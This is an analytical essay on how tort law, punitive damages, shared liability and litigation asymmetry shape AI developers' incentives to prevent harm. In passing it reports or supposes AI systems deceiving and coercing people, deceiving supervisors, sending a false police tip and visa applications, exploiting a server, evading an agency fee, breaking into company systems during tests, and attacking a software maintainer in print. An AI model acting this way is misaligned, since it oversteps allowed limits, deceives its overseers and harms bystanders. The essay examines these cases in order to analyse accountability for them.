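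The richest developers could perhaps pay for a disaster the size of Hurricane Katrina over several years, but none could pay for a pandemic. A company with $200 billion to lose could pay for at most 1.25 percent of a $16 trillion harm. Even the largest technology companies, whose market values are in the trillions, are worth far less than $16 trillion, and those values would probably collapse after such an event.

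### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk while they still have money. In a lawsuit over a small harm, the court would add punitive damages if the conduct that caused it also created a risk of harm too large to insure or compensate. The added damages would cover that risk.

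In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. A court could handle their injuries as an ordinary case. But the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and the developer could not have known that the harm would stop at a few illnesses.

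Suppose a developer's AI agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the developer has $200 billion to lose, it bears only $20 million of that, and other people bear the remaining $980 million. Suppose the flaws behind this risk also cause 20 small incidents a year, each doing $1 million of harm. Under Weil's proposal, courts would add $49 million of punitive damages for each small incident, which would make up the $980 million.

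Suppose a fix costing $300 million a year would halve both the risk of catastrophe and the number of incidents. It would prevent $510 million of expected harm, so it is worth the cost. But it would save the developer only $20 million in expected damages if courts awarded compensatory damages alone, compared with $510 million if they also awarded the punitive damages.

The main objection is that developers might prevent the small incidents without reducing the larger risk. Suppose a $50 million filter would stop 15 of the 20 incidents but do nothing about the catastrophe. It can't catch the other five, in which the agent deceives its supervisors. The filter saves the developer $750 million in damages. With it in place, the fix would save only $135 million more, so the developer skips the fix. The risk of catastrophe stays the same, but there are 15 fewer incidents to warn of it.

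Weil replies that courts should award the most punitive damages where the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk, rather than divide the damages evenly among the incidents. In the example, the whole $980 million would go to the five deception cases, at $196 million each. The filter would then save only $15 million and not be worth buying, while the fix would again save $510 million.

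To do this, courts would have to tell the two kinds of incident apart and estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, every award in the example should be ten times larger. Experts' estimates differ by at least that much. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5 percent, and he notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts it above 50 percent. Those are guesses about AI as a whole, but a jury would need a figure for one company's product.

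American law on punitive damages would also have to change. Most states require malice, recklessness or something similar, a condition Weil would drop. The constitutional limits would be harder to avoid. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the awards in the example are 49 and 196 times. The Court has taken into account harm that nearly happened. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million of punitive damages on top of $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and almost everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe would not be a party to the lawsuit.

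The proposal also depends on small harms that people can sue over, and some catastrophes might happen without any. Partly for this reason, it cannot replace other measures, and Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. The proposal works only if the developer can pay the punitive damages. Anthropic could pay $980 million a year, but a laboratory with $10 million of revenue could not, so it would remain judgment-proof even for the advance payment.

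### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman instead proposes shared residual liability, under which the other leading developers would have to cover whatever the company responsible for a catastrophe could not pay. He models this on American state guaranty funds, through which insurers pay the claims of a member that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

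Suppose a developer causes $500 billion of harm and can pay $200 billion. Three rivals with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent would owe $150 billion, $90 billion and $60 billion of the remaining $300 billion. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 1,000 a year, the largest rival would have an expected cost of $150 million a year for a risk it did not create.

Friedman expects shared liability to give competitors a reason to watch one another. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or insure each other through a jointly owned company, as many large American law firms do. They would also have a reason to share tools for detecting and controlling dangerous model behaviour. Such tools are easy to copy, so a developer earns little by inventing them, but giving them away would reduce the damages it expects to pay.

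The obvious problem is moral hazard, since a developer might take less care if its rivals would pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's main answer is that rivals would pay nothing until the responsible company had exhausted its own ability to pay, so its owners would have as much to lose as they do now. But he would consider exceptions, for example if the company were close to a major safety breakthrough or if a less scrupulous competitor might buy its assets. Nearly every large developer could claim one of these exceptions, and a developer that expected to be rescued would have less reason to be careful.

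The incentive to watch competitors may also be weaker than it looks. In the example, halving the responsible developer's risk would save its three rivals a combined $150 million a year, but the largest would gain only $75 million and the smallest $30 million. Each would prefer to leave the monitoring to the others. They would also need to see each other's unreleased models, which are among their most valuable secrets.

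Another difficulty is that the formula relies on computing power and revenue, which measure a company's size better than its care. A careful developer that grew would owe more than a reckless one that stayed small. The formula might discourage risky growth, but it would not reward good safety work unless it also measured that work.

The industry's money is limited too. A disaster that bankrupted one developer would probably cut the value of all the others at the same time as they had to come up with $300 billion. Some of them might then fail as well. Even together, developers could not pay for a $16 trillion pandemic. Foreign developers beyond the reach of American courts might pay nothing.

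Agreements among competitors could also break antitrust law, which generally forbids companies from jointly restricting competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would be lawful, but suggests writing an explicit exemption into the statute to remove any doubt. He also acknowledges that his scheme would do little if courts rarely held the first developer liable.

### Whether the race for market share matters more

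Trout had argued, as Weil does, that a shortage of assets was the main reason AI developers would take too little care. He changed his mind after going through their finances. He now thinks that $20 billion is not a very large sum for most of the leading companies, and that the standard judgment-proof model leaves out too much of what motivates their owners. He imagines a rule requiring OpenAI and xAI to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently.

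Trout thinks competition for market share does more damage. Many of the customers a developer loses by delaying a release go to a rival, so the delay costs the developer far more than it costs society. Suppose an extra month of testing would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. The delay would cost society $500 million, because people wait longer for a better model, and cost the developer $2 billion in lost business. The delay is worthwhile for society, but even a developer with unlimited money, certain to pay for every accident, would release the model early.

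Trout does not claim that competition always makes products less safe. A chatbot that stops inventing facts will win customers, so developers have good commercial reasons to prevent common, visible failures. But preventing a rare catastrophe wins very few customers. For start-ups, losing investors by falling behind is also a more immediate danger than a lawsuit.

OpenAI's recent behaviour fits this description. It has told investors to expect revenue to triple to about $105 billion next year. In February it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, which Altman had once called a last resort (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). This commercial decision may have had no effect on safety, but it suggests that the company will drop earlier commitments when it needs money.

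Trout's evidence on safety itself is weaker. He cites press reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model, and he notes that OpenAI closed its team working on the control of superhuman AI. He also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers said safety research should have a higher priority. When the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems like biased AI, the share was the same, but fewer people chose the answer "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the most neglected, though the survey measured opinions, not what companies do.

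These findings suggest that developers take too little care, but they do not show why. Some of the press coverage concerns Google and Meta, which could pay a $20 billion judgment many times over. This supports Trout's view that competition is to blame. However, developers test for dangerous capabilities to prevent harms such as a biological attack, which could cost trillions of dollars, and even Google and Meta are judgment-proof for harm on that scale.

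## Why a solvent developer can still expect to pay too little

Most harms that AI causes will be far too small to threaten the solvency of Google, Meta or Anthropic. Whether these companies have a financial reason to prevent such harms depends mainly on how likely they are to have to pay for them.

### A $100 million harm at a discount

Suppose a flaw in a developer's model does $100 million of harm. The developer can afford to pay for all of it, but victims trace only 40 percent of such harms to a model, only half of those victims sue, and only half of those who sue win. The developer then has a 10 percent chance of paying, so its expected payment is $10 million.

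Lawsuits are also slow. If the developer pays five years later and can earn 10 percent a year on its money until then, the expected cost of $10 million is equivalent to about $6.2 million today ($10 million ÷ 1.1⁵). Investors in a fast-growing company may expect 20 percent a year, which would reduce the cost to about $4 million.

Suppose the flaw has a 20 percent chance of causing this harm, and a $5 million fix would remove it. The fix would prevent $20 million of expected harm but save the developer only $1.2 million, so the developer leaves the flaw in place. Negligence law would probably not change that decision. In Shavell's accident example, even a company that can avoid all liability by being careful stops taking care once it expects to pay for less than 20 percent of the harm.

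Interest can offset the delay. Many American states add interest for the years before a judgment, though often at a fixed rate and not on every kind of damages. If the court added 10 percent a year, the expected cost would return to $10 million.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a chance of escaping payment reduces the expected payment for every accident by the same percentage, while limited assets cap the payment. A rich developer that expects to escape payment nine times out of ten therefore has too little reason to prevent harms of any size. But it still has some reason to limit the damage, whereas a company with too few assets may have none.

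### Raising the damages to make up for the chance of escape

Courts could offset the chance that a company escapes payment by raising damages. If a company pays damages D with probability p, its expected payment is pD, which equals the harm h when D = h/p. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) uses this rule to decide when courts should award damages beyond compensation. If the company has a 10 percent chance of paying, total damages should be ten times the harm, of which nine times the harm is punitive. If it is certain to pay, punitive damages should normally be zero, however badly it behaved.

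For a delay of t years at interest rate r, the formula becomes D = h(1 + r)^t / p. In the example, D is about 16 times the harm, or $1.61 billion.

American law bases punitive damages on how badly the defendant behaved rather than on its chance of escaping liability, and juries often hear how rich the defendant is. Calandrillo (2012), a law professor, argues that courts should drop the requirement of outrageous conduct when a defendant has escaped liability before, even by luck. He also thinks that large awards based on outrage alone can deter too much and raise prices.

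Constitutional limits are a bigger obstacle to Weil's proposal. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a car insurer that had refused to settle claims against a customer, Curtis Campbell, for the $50,000 his policy covered. State Farm told him his assets were safe, but a jury found him liable for $185,849, and the company at first refused to pay the excess. Campbell sued, and the Utah courts eventually awarded him $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

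The Utah Supreme Court had relied partly on testimony that State Farm's secretive conduct would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. By the multiplier formula, that would justify damages of $50 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court found the $145 million punitive award excessive. It limited most punitive awards to single-digit multiples of compensation, and said that where compensation is already substantial, punitive damages might be limited to the same amount. The Utah court then reduced the punitive damages to about $9 million. Polinsky supports the multiplier, but he had joined other scholars in a brief asking the U.S. Supreme Court to overturn the award.

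The table shows how likely payment must be for damages at each ratio to restore full deterrence.

| Punitive damages for each $1 of compensation | Total damages as a multiple of the harm | Chance of paying needed, no delay | Chance of paying needed, five-year delay at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | 50% | 81% |
| $4 | 5 | 20% | 32% |
| $9 | 10 | 10% | 16% |

In the $100 million example, correcting the shortfall would take about $15 of punitive damages for each $1 of compensation. Since $100 million is a substantial sum, a court might allow only $1 for each $1, which would raise the developer's expected cost from $6.2 million to $12.4 million.

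Courts have more freedom to award punitive damages far above compensation when each victim's loss is small. The Supreme Court has accepted that a higher ratio between the two may be lawful if an injury is hard to detect. In *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), two guests bitten by bedbugs in a Chicago motel each won $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of 37 to 1. Judge Richard Posner upheld the award partly because the motel might otherwise have escaped punishment for most of its infested rooms. An AI developer that knowingly let its model cheat many users out of small sums would be in a similar position.

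A damages multiplier is meant to make a company pay for injuries to victims who don't sue, but a court may not openly charge the developer for those injuries. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court refused to let courts decide other people's hypothetical claims, and it took the same position in *Philip Morris*.

Courts would also have to estimate p, which is hard for harms that nobody noticed. In *Deterrence and Damages*, the law professor Richard Craswell treats the multiplier as only one of several ways to correct incentives. Polinsky and Shavell themselves doubt that punitive damages are a good way to punish companies, because shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead of the responsible employees. That objection is weaker when the goal is deterrence, since a company that expects to pay more still has a reason to supervise its staff better.

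### Losses nobody sues over

The $100 million harm could be a single disaster or a $200 loss for each of half a million people. Hardly anyone would sue alone over $200. American injury lawyers commonly work for about a third of what they recover, and a third of $200 would not pay for an hour of their time. Unless the victims can sue together, the developer's chance of paying is close to zero.

AI is likely to cause many small losses because a flaw in one model can reach all of its hundreds of millions of users. A model might give slightly wrong advice about tax deductions, or book a more expensive flight than the user asked for. Many people who claimed too small a deduction would never find out, unlike the man who paid nearly 4,000 euros after his agent agreed to a Davos sponsorship, who knew what had gone wrong.

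Other victims know they have suffered a loss but cannot tell that AI played a part. A company whose customer records are stolen may never learn that a model wrote the insecure code or helped the thief find the weakness. By the time an investigator finds out, the deadline for suing may have passed. American deadlines for injury claims are often two or three years, although many states count only from when the victim could reasonably have discovered the injury.

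### When only the developer knows

Some recent incidents became known only because the developer searched its own records. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of a test. It submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, suggesting that it had seen someone matching a suspect's description. The site marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than 11 weeks later.

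Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases and reports that they had minimal real-world impact. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes more of the report. The test's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. In another case, a Claude model used a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it. In a third, Claude Mythos 5 found a way to query a state agency's database without paying the usual fee.

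The State Department waited longer to be told. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that an Anthropic model submitted one visa application through the department's public website in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department in October. Officials said they had processed none of the applications.

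The police could have found the tip in their own records, but they had no reason to connect an anonymous message with an AI company. Anthropic had the record of what its model did, but even it needed several attempts to find everything in its logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The company's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the company noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

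Few victims could have matched that search. Liability gives a developer little reason to undertake it, because people can sue over each incident it discloses. The multiplier would make this worse if courts applied it to harms that a company reported itself. The formula calls for no more than compensation from a developer that finds and discloses every harm, because that developer has a 100 percent chance of facing the claim.

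After Anthropic's disclosures, the White House told AI companies that they had to report such incidents. But Curi and colleagues note that the White House did not explain in its statement what would happen to a company that did not report one. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but a single false tip would not count as one.

### Proving that the model did it

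A victim who suspects a model must still prove that it caused the harm, and several companies may have been involved. One company trains the model, another may adapt it, a third builds it into a product and a fourth uses the product. In the four break-ins at Anthropic, an outside partner had built the tests. A setup mistake connected Claude to the open internet, although it had been told that it was in a simulation.

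*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system launches other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user asked for something lawful and did not know about the copying, the developer can argue that its system has many lawful uses, and nobody can sue the agents. The example is most persuasive for claims that depend on knowledge or control, as some copyright claims do. Negligence requires neither, so a developer that failed to limit what its agents could download might still be liable.

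Yao describes an incident from February 2026. A volunteer who maintains a piece of software rejected a code contribution from an AI agent, and the agent published an article attacking him. The agent's operator had given it wide freedom and did not read the article before it was published. The possible defendants include the operator, the maker of the agent software and the developer of the model. Each can blame the others, and the victim has to find out which instruction or design choice produced the article.

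The best evidence is the log of the interaction, which records the instructions, the tools the agent used and the steps it took. Yao would make this log the main evidence in such cases and treat keeping one as part of reasonable care. The log now often belongs to the developer or its business customer, and neither has to keep it forever. OpenAI, for example, normally erases chats within 30 days after a consumer deletes them.

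American plaintiffs can demand internal documents through discovery once a case gets past its early stages. To get that far, they need enough facts to make the claim plausible, which is difficult when those facts are in the developer's logs. If a company destroyed electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal court can let the jury presume the records were unfavorable to the company. But the duty to preserve records begins only when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, so routine deletion before then usually carries no penalty. Discovery is also expensive, and a rich developer can drive the cost up further.

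Some harms would be hard to prove even with perfect logs. Suppose voice-cloning tools increase a certain kind of fraud from 100 cases a year to 150. For any one victim, the chance that the fraud would not have happened without the tools is 50 in 150, or 33 percent. That falls short of the "more likely than not" standard, so if nobody can identify the 50 extra victims, all 150 lose, and the developers pay nothing for the 50 frauds their tools caused. If the tools had increased fraud from 100 cases to 201, all 201 victims could in theory win, and the developers would then pay for about twice the harm they caused.

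Paying each victim in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the harm would solve both problems, but American courts rarely do this. The California Supreme Court came close in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES could not tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them sue the leading manufacturers for shares of the damages based on sales. Few other states have adopted this rule. Dividing damages by sales also suits AI badly, because the DES pills were essentially identical, while some voice tools are much easier to misuse than others.

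### Europe's answer to missing evidence

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive deals with several of these problems. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, and a company that supplies a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A developer whose model is built into someone else's app could therefore be a defendant.

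The victim must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. This gives Europeans part of what Americans get through discovery, which most continental legal systems had never offered.

The directive then lets the court presume facts in the victim's favour:

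- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes.
- If the case is so technically complex that proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

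The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In the $100 million example, if the new rules raised a victim's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, the developer's chance of paying would rise from 10 to 16 percent. If stronger cases also led 80 percent of victims to sue, it would reach about 26 percent. It could not exceed 40 percent, because victims never trace the other 60 percent of harms to a model and so do not know whom to sue. European courts seldom make up the difference by awarding punitive damages in the cases they do hear, so regulators' fines, often set as a share of revenue, have to do so.

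Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and lost data. It excludes property and data used only for work, as well as purely financial losses, discrimination and damage to reputation. The software maintainer attacked by an AI agent and a job applicant rejected by a biased system would therefore have no claim under the directive.

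The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such cases in 2022. It would have helped people suing under national fault-based laws, including for discrimination, by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. These victims still depend on 27 national legal systems with different rules on proof.

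### Section 230 and the fight over new shields

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. This is the main reason people can rarely sue a social network over a user's post. A service loses this protection if it helped create or develop the content, even in part.

A chatbot composes its own answers, so Section 230 probably does not protect its developer. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the law's main authors, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. A developer could still argue that an answer merely repeats what a user typed or what a website said, and this argument is strongest for a search tool that quotes its sources. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it first asked the court to dismiss a Florida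 mother's suit over her son's death. It argued instead that the chatbot's words were protected speech, and in 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage. Section 230 also does not apply to intellectual property claims, so it is no defence to copyright suits over training data.

Section 230's larger effect on AI may be indirect. If someone uses a model to make a defamatory video and posts it on a social network, the statute will usually protect the network. The person who made the video may be anonymous or have no money, in which case the developer is the only defendant worth suing.

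Developers also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard American terms cap what it owes a user at $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. Courts may refuse to enforce such a cap, particularly after a serious injury, and it does not bind people who never agreed to it.

Politicians have proposed both new shields and new grounds for suing:

| Proposal | Effect on developers |
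|---|---|
| RISE Act, introduced in the US Senate by Cynthia Lummis (2025) | Protects a developer from civil suits over errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use its system, if it publishes specified information about the model |
| AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley (2025) | Treats AI systems as products and lets individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue over defects |
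| Illinois SB 3444, supported by OpenAI (2026) | Protects frontier developers from liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, if they were not reckless and had published safety documents |
| White House legislative framework (2026) | Asks Congress to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models |

Neither Senate bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

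The RISE Act is based on the assumption that professionals can judge when to trust a model. A doctor who pays for a model's mistakes has a reason to choose a reliable one, and her malpractice insurer might require it. But unlike the developer, she cannot inspect the training data or run thousands of tests. If the law makes only the doctor pay, the developer's incentive to prevent errors depends on how many customers it would lose because of them.

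Under the Illinois proposal, a developer that could pay for only a small part of a catastrophe would no longer have to pay for even that part, unless it had acted recklessly or on purpose. A company could publish a safety plan, follow it carelessly and still be protected, although supporters of such shields argue that they reward companies for publishing these plans. The White House proposal could go further for harms caused by criminals, depending on how Congress defined a penalty. For example, it could stop a state from holding a developer liable for helping a fraudster, even where a cheap safeguard would have prevented the fraud.

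## How a richer defendant changes a lawsuit

A victim who can trace the harm to a developer, and whose claim no statute blocks, still has to win in court. Lawsuits against large companies often involve a litigation asymmetry, a lasting difference between the two sides in money, information or what they stand to lose. A developer with more money can hire more experts and wait longer for a result. It may also know things the victim doesn't, such as what its model did and which documents would hurt its case. A developer with more at stake will spend heavily to win a small case if losing would lead to many others.

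### Why it helps to be in court often

In 1974 the American law professor Marc Galanter published *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer call it perhaps the most influential article ever published in the study of law and society in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* Its main distinction, which Galanter restated in *Afterword*, is between one-shotters, who go to court only occasionally, and repeat players, who fight many similar cases over time. An injured motorist is usually a one-shotter, and the other driver's insurance company is a repeat player.

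A repeat player learns from each case, keeps specialist lawyers and writes its contracts with the next dispute in mind. It can also accept losing a case if it does well overall. Galanter's most important point for deterrence is that a repeat player cares about the legal rules as well as the money. It can settle the cases it might lose and litigate the ones likely to set a useful precedent. Companies facing thousands of similar claims often settle just before a test trial. A one-shotter offered a good settlement has little reason to refuse it for the sake of later victims.

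Character.AI may be an example. It failed to get the Florida mother's suit dismissed on free-speech grounds, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. As a result, no appeals court has ruled on the speech argument in her case, although the answer matters to every chatbot company. The settlement may simply have suited both sides, since the families avoided years of appeals.

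Court records fit Galanter's account. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* cites research in which governments did better than businesses, and businesses better than individuals. In the federal appeals courts between 1925 and 1988, well-organised repeat players were much more likely to win than one-shotters. But win rates are weak evidence of how much resources matter. A repeat player that settles its bad cases will win most of the others even before a fair judge, and governments benefit from rules under which courts defer to them.

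### A contest with unequal stakes

A simple contest model shows how unequal stakes can affect a lawsuit. Suppose a flaw in a developer's AI model costs each of ten small companies $5 million, and one of them sues. If it wins, the other nine will make the same claim and collect, but if it loses, they will give up. The plaintiff therefore has $5 million at stake, while the developer has $50 million.

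The model assumes that the plaintiff's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the plaintiff spends x and the developer spends y, the chance is x/(x + y). Each side keeps spending until another dollar would improve its expected result by less than a dollar. If the plaintiff has A at stake and the developer has B, the solution is:

- The plaintiff spends A²B/(A + B)².
- The developer spends AB²/(A + B)².
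- The plaintiff's chance of winning is A/(A + B).

In a claim for $5 million, the plaintiff spends about $0.4 million, the developer spends about $4.1 million, and the plaintiff wins 9 percent of the time. After legal costs, the plaintiff can expect to gain about $41,000. If each side had $5 million at stake, both would spend $1.25 million and the plaintiff would win half the time.

Neither company in this example is short of money. The table compares unequal stakes with the other two advantages, money and information. In the money row, the plaintiff can raise only $100,000. In the information row, the plaintiff gets half as much from each dollar it spends, because it has to pay experts to learn what the developer already knows.

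| Developer's advantage | Plaintiff spends | Developer spends | Plaintiff's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 million | $1.25 million | 50% |
| Money | $0.1 million | $0.6 million | 14% |
| Information | $1.1 million | $1.1 million | 33% |
| Stakes | $0.4 million | $4.1 million | 9% |

Which of these problems matters most depends on the numbers chosen, but each needs a different remedy regardless. A loan or a richer backer would fix the plaintiff's lack of money but not the unequal stakes. Orders to disclose documents would help only with the lack of information.

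The assumption that the developer has more at stake fits OpenAI well. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed new complaints against the company in one week of October 2026. The states filed separately but used the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so a ruling on one would make the rulings on the others much easier to predict.

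In the example, the developer expects to pay $4.5 million in damages across all ten claims and $4.1 million to lawyers. The total, about $8.7 million, is 17 percent of the $50 million of harm, and nearly half of it goes to lawyers rather than victims. The developer would pay up to $8.7 million to settle the first case if the other nine plaintiffs never learned of the settlement, and the first plaintiff would accept anything over $41,000. This is one reason companies like confidential settlements.

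### What pooling does to the odds

If several victims sue together, their combined stake grows while the developer's stays at $50 million.

| Claims in the first suit | Plaintiffs spend | Developer spends | Plaintiffs' chance of winning | Expected gain per claim, after costs | Developer's expected cost as a share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.4 million | $4.1 million | 9% | $41,000 | 17% |
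| 5 | $5.6 million | $11.1 million | 33% | $556,000 | 56% |
| 10 | $12.5 million | $12.5 million | 50% | $1.25 million | 75% |

Pooling all ten claims makes each worth about 30 times as much, with the same evidence and law. Galanter saw this possibility, and Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead*, a short guide to his essay, presents coordinated action by the have-nots as one of its central questions.

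The victims may not manage to join forces on their own. Each would prefer to let another company pay for the first suit and then rely on the result, and they may not know about one another. A developer can also put an arbitration clause in its terms of service that requires customers to bring their claims individually. Even if ten companies do join forces, they still need to raise $12.5 million.

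### Merits, judges and fee rules

The model treats strong and weak cases alike, so it underestimates the plaintiff's chance of winning a strong one. If the evidence is so clear that a dollar spent by the plaintiff achieves as much as ten spent by the developer, the plaintiff's chance returns to 50 percent, even though the developer has ten times as much at stake.

Spending also has diminishing returns, since the twentieth lawyer adds less than the second and a court will read only so many pages. If the odds depend on the square roots of the two sides' spending, the lone plaintiff wins 24 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent in the basic model.

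Judges can limit spending directly. Federal rules restrict discovery to what is proportionate to the case, taking into account the parties' resources and access to information. Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* describes several such rulings in a dispute between authors and OpenAI. The judge refused to make OpenAI search its files with the authors' preferred terms, because the authors had already lost that argument. He also ordered the authors to hand over material from their agents or certify that there was no more, and he blamed both sides for failing to resolve the matter themselves.

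Rules on legal fees also affect how much each side spends. American litigants normally pay their own lawyers whether they win or lose, while most other countries make the loser pay at least part of the winner's costs. In the contest model, making the loser pay everything would remove any limit on spending, because each extra dollar a side spent would lower its chance of paying the combined bill by just enough to leave its expected costs unchanged. Real courts avoid this by awarding only reasonable costs.

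A loser-pays rule also deters one-shotters more than repeat players, because a single loss could ruin a one-shotter. For this reason, England has since 2013 protected most people who lose injury claims from paying the defendant's costs. In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers, but there are exceptions. In trade secrets cases, for example, a court can make a plaintiff who sued in bad faith pay the defendant's legal fees.

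A US judge dismissed a lawsuit in which Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI then asked xAI for $1 million in legal fees, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026). That sum is negligible for either company, but the risk of owing it would stop many individuals from suing.

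### What it costs to sue an AI developer

The New York Times Company sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its journalism to build their models. It spent $10.8 million on its AI lawsuits in 2024 and $13.3 million in 2025, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026). In 2026 it spent another $4.2 million in the first quarter and $4.6 million in the second (PPC Land, 2026), and $3.8 million in the third (久遠, *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増*, 2026). The total is about $36.7 million in less than three years.

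The Times can afford its 2025 legal bill, which was about half a percent of its $2.8 billion revenue and 3 percent of its operating profit. It ended the year with $1.2 billion in cash and marketable securities and no debt. A publisher a hundredth of its size would have needed almost half of a year's revenue to pay the same bill. Smaller publishers can sue more cheaply by joining with others or copying the Times's arguments, but copying depends on another publisher paying to develop those arguments first.

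OpenAI does not publish its legal spending, so outsiders cannot check whether it is spending ten times as much. The Times is also an unusual plaintiff. It is suing for billions of dollars and has a continuing interest in what AI companies must pay for news, so the model would predict that it spends heavily, while an illustrator with one claim would not.

### Fights over evidence

Discovery can favour the poorer side. Under the usual American rule, each side pays to search its own records, and a large developer has far more records than an individual. A plaintiff can therefore impose large costs with a short list of requests, and companies often complain that this forces them to settle weak claims. But the plaintiff has to pay experts to interpret the records, and the developer decides how its systems store the evidence.

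In the Times's case, the most valuable evidence was the record of what ChatGPT had told its users, which might show how often it reproduced articles. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that almost all the conversations had nothing to do with the case and that disclosing them would invade its users' privacy. The district judge upheld the order in January 2026, more than two years after the Times sued.

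In an earlier dispute over training data, the Times's lawyers had to search the data on computers that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024 they told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of the results. They said they had no reason to think this was deliberate. OpenAI replied that a change the Times had requested to the computer's settings had caused the problem, and that it did not believe any files had been lost. Even on OpenAI's account, the Times spent time and money that a company searching its own data would not have had to spend.

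Discovery can intrude on the private lives of individuals who sue. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's lawyers asked the family for documents from his memorial services, including photographs, eulogies and lists of the people who attended, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Futurism's *Blinking in Disbelief*. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment".

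OpenAI has defended its wider approach to the case by saying that the family quoted Adam's chats selectively and that the court should see the full picture. In November 2025 it told the court that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A company that blames a death on something else has a legitimate reason to look for people who knew the victim, but OpenAI could probably have found them without asking for the eulogies. Whatever their purpose, such requests make a lawsuit harder for a grieving family to bear, and the contest model leaves out this burden because it includes only money.

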